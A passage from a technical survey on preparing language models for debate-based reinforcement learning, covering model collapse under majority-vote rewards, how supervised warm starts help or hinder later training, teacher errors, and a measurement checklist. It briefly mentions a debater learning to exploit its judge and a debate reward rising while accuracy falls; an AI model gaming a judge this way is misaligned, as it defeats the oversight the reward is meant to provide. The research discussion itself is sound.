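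The Llama results suggest the opposite. The general base model collapsed first, followed by a mathematics-specialised base model, the fine-tuned model and finally the instruction-tuned one. Fine-tuning seems to have delayed collapse longer than mathematical pretraining alone did. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train one copy of a base model on mathematical content as plain text and another copy on the same content as demonstrations, then train both with the same reward.

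### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues based the readiness test described earlier, the Model Collapse Step, on these differences. It is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% when the model is trained with the majority-vote reward.

In a comparison of seven models, the order in which the models collapsed matched their gains from training with an answer key better than a sampling test did. The sampling test measured how much a model's score rises when it gets 256 attempts to produce one correct answer instead of a single attempt. The seven collapse runs took 662 steps and about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion tokens for training all seven with an answer key.

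Measuring reward accuracy requires labels, even though training for the test does not. Without labels, a team could see that the copies increasingly agreed, but not whether their answers were correct. A few hundred labelled problems would be enough to check this.

The evidence also supports only a coarse distinction, since three of the models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195. Some larger models collapsed earlier than smaller ones, although they were presumably better at mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that extra capacity makes a model more sensitive to noisy labels. These results may not carry over to debate, because a model that resists false majorities might still learn to exploit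 a judge.

### When fine-tuning gets in the way

A warm start can also reduce what reinforcement learning achieves later, though developers disagree about how serious this is. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) contrasts DeepSeek's view that a "cold start" (supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning) is necessary with Meta's warning, in its Llama 4 report, that too much fine-tuning may constrain later learning.

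Their own experiments, which used more than a million GPU hours, suggest that the effect of adding demonstrations depends on the model. For Mistral-NeMo-12B, more demonstrations improved both the fine-tuned model and the final one. For Qwen3-4B-Base, demonstrations substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but did not improve the final result, and repeating them made it worse. Mistral probably had more to learn from the demonstrations. If so, a warm start would be most useful for the weakest models, but results from two models are not enough to establish that.

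The score after fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning is enough. Fine-tuning for eight passes over the same examples instead of two raised the score but led to a worse result after reinforcement learning. Short demonstrations also raised accuracy quickly but left less to gain from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, predicted the final result better. Its rank correlation with that result was 0.92 to 0.98 across four comparisons, against 0.69 to 0.78 for single-attempt accuracy. A rising loss on held-out demonstrations was also a warning sign, even while accuracy was still improving.

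*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that neither pass@k nor majority-vote accuracy always predicts how models will rank after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues had varied the data and the amount of training, but this study varied the fine-tuning objective and tested the models on logic puzzles. The objective that gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base its best score before reinforcement learning gave it the worst score afterwards. *PriFT* (2026) reports a similar case in which a method called DFT produced a stronger model than ordinary fine-tuning, but that model gained less from later training, especially when it had 16 attempts.

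Lost variety is a likely reason. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model an artificial form of arithmetic. In some problems, the model must find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest working forwards. In others, it is given the result and must find the starting number, which is easiest working backwards. They trained one group of models on only forward solutions, another on only backward solutions, and a third on both, with the method chosen at random for each problem.

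| Demonstrations | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards, on harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both | About 80% | At least 95% |

All three groups looked equally ready for reinforcement learning. During it, the models with both methods learned to pick the right one for each problem, while the others had no choice of method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge during this training. This is a reason to give a debater demonstrations that solve the same problem in several ways, such as subtracting the overlap in the counting problem and listing the numbers directly. However, the experiment used an answer key, and a debate judge would have to prefer the better method for debaters to learn the same selection.

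### Keeping the policy able to explore

Researchers have proposed changes to fine-tuning that preserve more of the original policy. Zhang and colleagues give each token of a demonstration a weight that depends on the text after it:

weight of token t = γ^(T−t) · ∏ (policy's probability of token j / teacher's probability of token j), for all j > t.

T is the length of the demonstration and γ is a discount of at most 1. When γ is 1, if the policy gives the rest of a solution a tenth of the probability that the teacher gave it, the step before it counts a tenth as much. Training therefore gives less weight to openings that the policy is unlikely to continue as the teacher did. With one such weighting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 38.3% of the logic puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

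*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the size of each change. Once a token's probability has risen 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model, training stops pushing it up until the copy is updated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3% on mathematics with this method and 52.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was larger on other subjects (64.1% against 59.9%).

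Both methods favour demonstrations that resemble what the policy might write anyway. This is sensible for a competent model, but a policy that cannot solve the problem needs some steps it would not have written. One compromise would be to start with a short phase of ordinary fine-tuning and restrict the changes afterwards.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of the memorisation blamed on imitation comes from using one fixed instruction template throughout training. Models they trained on varied prompts followed new versions of the instructions. On the researchers' tests, models also trained on step-by-step solutions matched or beat those trained with reinforcement learning. A team preparing a model for debate could likewise vary the instructions for the critic and the judge. This might have helped He and colleagues' small base model,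 which could verify its own puzzle solutions with only one of two prompts.

### Errors from the teacher

Demonstrations can teach a model mistakes as easily as skills. In the Cell-o1 experiment, o1 attempted each of 10,155 training puzzles eight times, and the researchers kept only 3,912 solutions that matched the known cell types. Since o1 solved only 19% of the test puzzles, most unfiltered demonstrations would have contained wrong labels. The trained model could then outperform o1 because reinforcement learning also used the true labels. If the reward came from peer judgement instead, nothing outside the policy would correct mistakes the filter missed.

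Teachers' errors are especially dangerous in self-play because every player learns them. Suppose the demonstrations of counting problems add the sizes of two lists without subtracting the overlap, giving a wrong total of 53. Before the warm start, the policy might have given varied answers, with 53 appearing only occasionally. Afterwards, the solver writes 53 fluently, the critic finds no error and the judge accepts it. The model would pass a check of its format and role-playing even though its comparison accuracy on such problems had fallen.

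Using several teachers from different model families should make their errors less uniform. Keeping the judge out of the warm start would also help, but the setup would no longer be pure peer judgement. Checking final answers removes many bad demonstrations, but not those that reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning.

The teacher does not have to be a strong solver if correct solutions are available. Cetin and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model each question with its solution and trained it to write an explanation connecting the two. The reward was higher when the explanation made the solution more predictable to a student model, and lower when the steps were implausible to a student given only the question. This penalty discouraged the teacher from simply repeating the answer. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 of these explanations raised its average on three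 tests from 39.2% to 49.5%, compared with 46.6% after fine-tuning on demonstrations from much larger models.

A supervised warm start still requires known solutions, which debate was meant to do without. If a team has answers to all its problems, it can use them as a verifiable reward and skip the debate. A warm start makes more sense when answers exist only for part of a subject. The policy could learn from demonstrations on easier problems and continue with debates on harder ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models moved from demonstrations with two to five steps to problems with six to nine, but their training used an answer key throughout. No one has tested whether a debate reward could replace the answer key once the harder problems begin. If a policy already solves some easier problems, practice on those may make demonstrations unnecessary.

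### Demonstrations of solving and of judging

Most warm starts teach a model to solve problems. For debate, a team could also teach judging, using demonstrations that show correct and incorrect answers with sound verdicts. The table uses the earlier recursion for the solve rate to show how the two might compare, assuming that solving demonstrations raise p from 2% to 20%, that judging demonstrations raise q from 0.55 to 0.75, and that q then stays constant.

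| Demonstrations | p at the start | q | Round in which p passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.55 | 41 |
| Solving | 20% | 0.55 | 15 |
| Judging | 2% | 0.75 | 10 |
| Both | 20% | 0.75 | 4 |

The sizes of these improvements are invented, so the table does not show that demonstrations of judging are better. But the two kinds of demonstrations fail in different ways. If p is zero, a better judge has no correct answer to choose. If q is 0.45, the debates undo the warm start, and a policy that demonstrations have raised to 20% falls back below 10% within eight rounds.

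Arnesen and colleagues' judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is the best example of learning from verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone persuader 72% of the time, although the persuader defended the right answer in only half the cases, and its stated probabilities were overconfident. Fine-tuning on human verdicts made it more accurate and better calibrated, both in debates and with a single persuader. But this judge was far stronger than the 8-billion-parameter debaters, and a weak policy may lack the knowledge to apply the same lessons. Kenton and colleagues' work suggests another difficulty. The critics they trained from true labels learned to classify solutions much more readily than to lead a judge to the right verdict.

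Teaching a model to solve problems can make it a worse judge. He et al. concluded that self-verification depends on the ability to follow instructions. In experiments by Zhu et al., ordinary fine-tuning on long mathematics solutions cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test of this ability from 73.9% to 54.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 78.1% to 33.5%. The restricted form of fine-tuning kept the scores at 73.0% and 69.8%, but this protection disappeared when ordinary fine-tuning came first. The compromise that suits a weak solver may therefore need to include examples of judging or general instructions.

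The two kinds of demonstration can also overlap. A verdict that rejects 53 because "15, 30 and the other multiples of 15 count twice" is much more instructive than a bare label of "wrong", because it shows the judge what to look for and the solver which step is missing. Verdicts should also cover the policy's own mistakes, because a judge trained on careless errors may not recognise the coherent ones that a newly fine-tuned solver makes.

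### What to measure before debate training

The following procedure combines these results. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, and its thresholds are rough. It requires a few hundred held-out problems that have known answers and resemble the problems planned for debate.

1. **Check the scoring.** Score the same outputs with a more flexible answer extractor, then repeat the test with a longer token limit and a different prompt. If accuracy jumps, the model needs a fix to the format, and a small set of formatting demonstrations should be enough.

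2. **Measure how often correct answers appear.** Sample 256 answers to each problem. If c of n answers are correct, the estimated chance that k attempts include a success is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two correct answers out of 256 give a pass@64 of 44%. No correct answer in 256 suggests a solve rate below about 1.2%. If this happens on nearly every problem, try easier problems that need the same skill. If the policy fails those too, use demonstrations of solving.

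3. **Look at the wrong answers.** If they are scattered, more sampling may be enough for the correct answer to stand out. If one wrong answer leads on many problems, find the step that produces it and demonstrate that step, since voting and self-play would reinforce the mistake.

4. **Measure q on the policy's own answers.** Show the judge pairs with one correct answer, in both orders, with and without a critic. With 400 independent pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points. At a solve rate of 2%, collecting 400 different correct answers takes about 20,000 samples. Report the result separately for the most common wrong answers, because a good average can hide one that usually beats the correct answer. If q is not clearly above 0.5 there, use a stronger judge or demonstrations of judging before starting debates. If q is high and the policy solves a reasonable share of problems,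 a warm start may be unnecessary.

5. **Keep the warm start short and varied.** Save several versions of the model during fine-tuning. Compare them by pass@64 and by the variety of their methods as well as by single-attempt accuracy, and stop if the loss on held-out demonstrations starts to climb. Then measure q and instruction-following again. If the solve rate has risen but q has fallen, add demonstrations of judging or keep the original model as the judge.

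6. **Run a short trial.** Train the original model and the fine-tuned one with the same debate reward for perhaps 100 steps, and score both on the labelled problems. A majority-vote run can add the Model Collapse Step as a second warning, but should not replace the debate trial. If the debate reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, the judge is the problem, and more demonstrations of solving are unlikely to fix it. If accuracy rises only in the fine-tuned model, the warm start has made debate training possible. If it rises equally in both, the demonstrations may still have improved the starting score, but debate did not depend on them.
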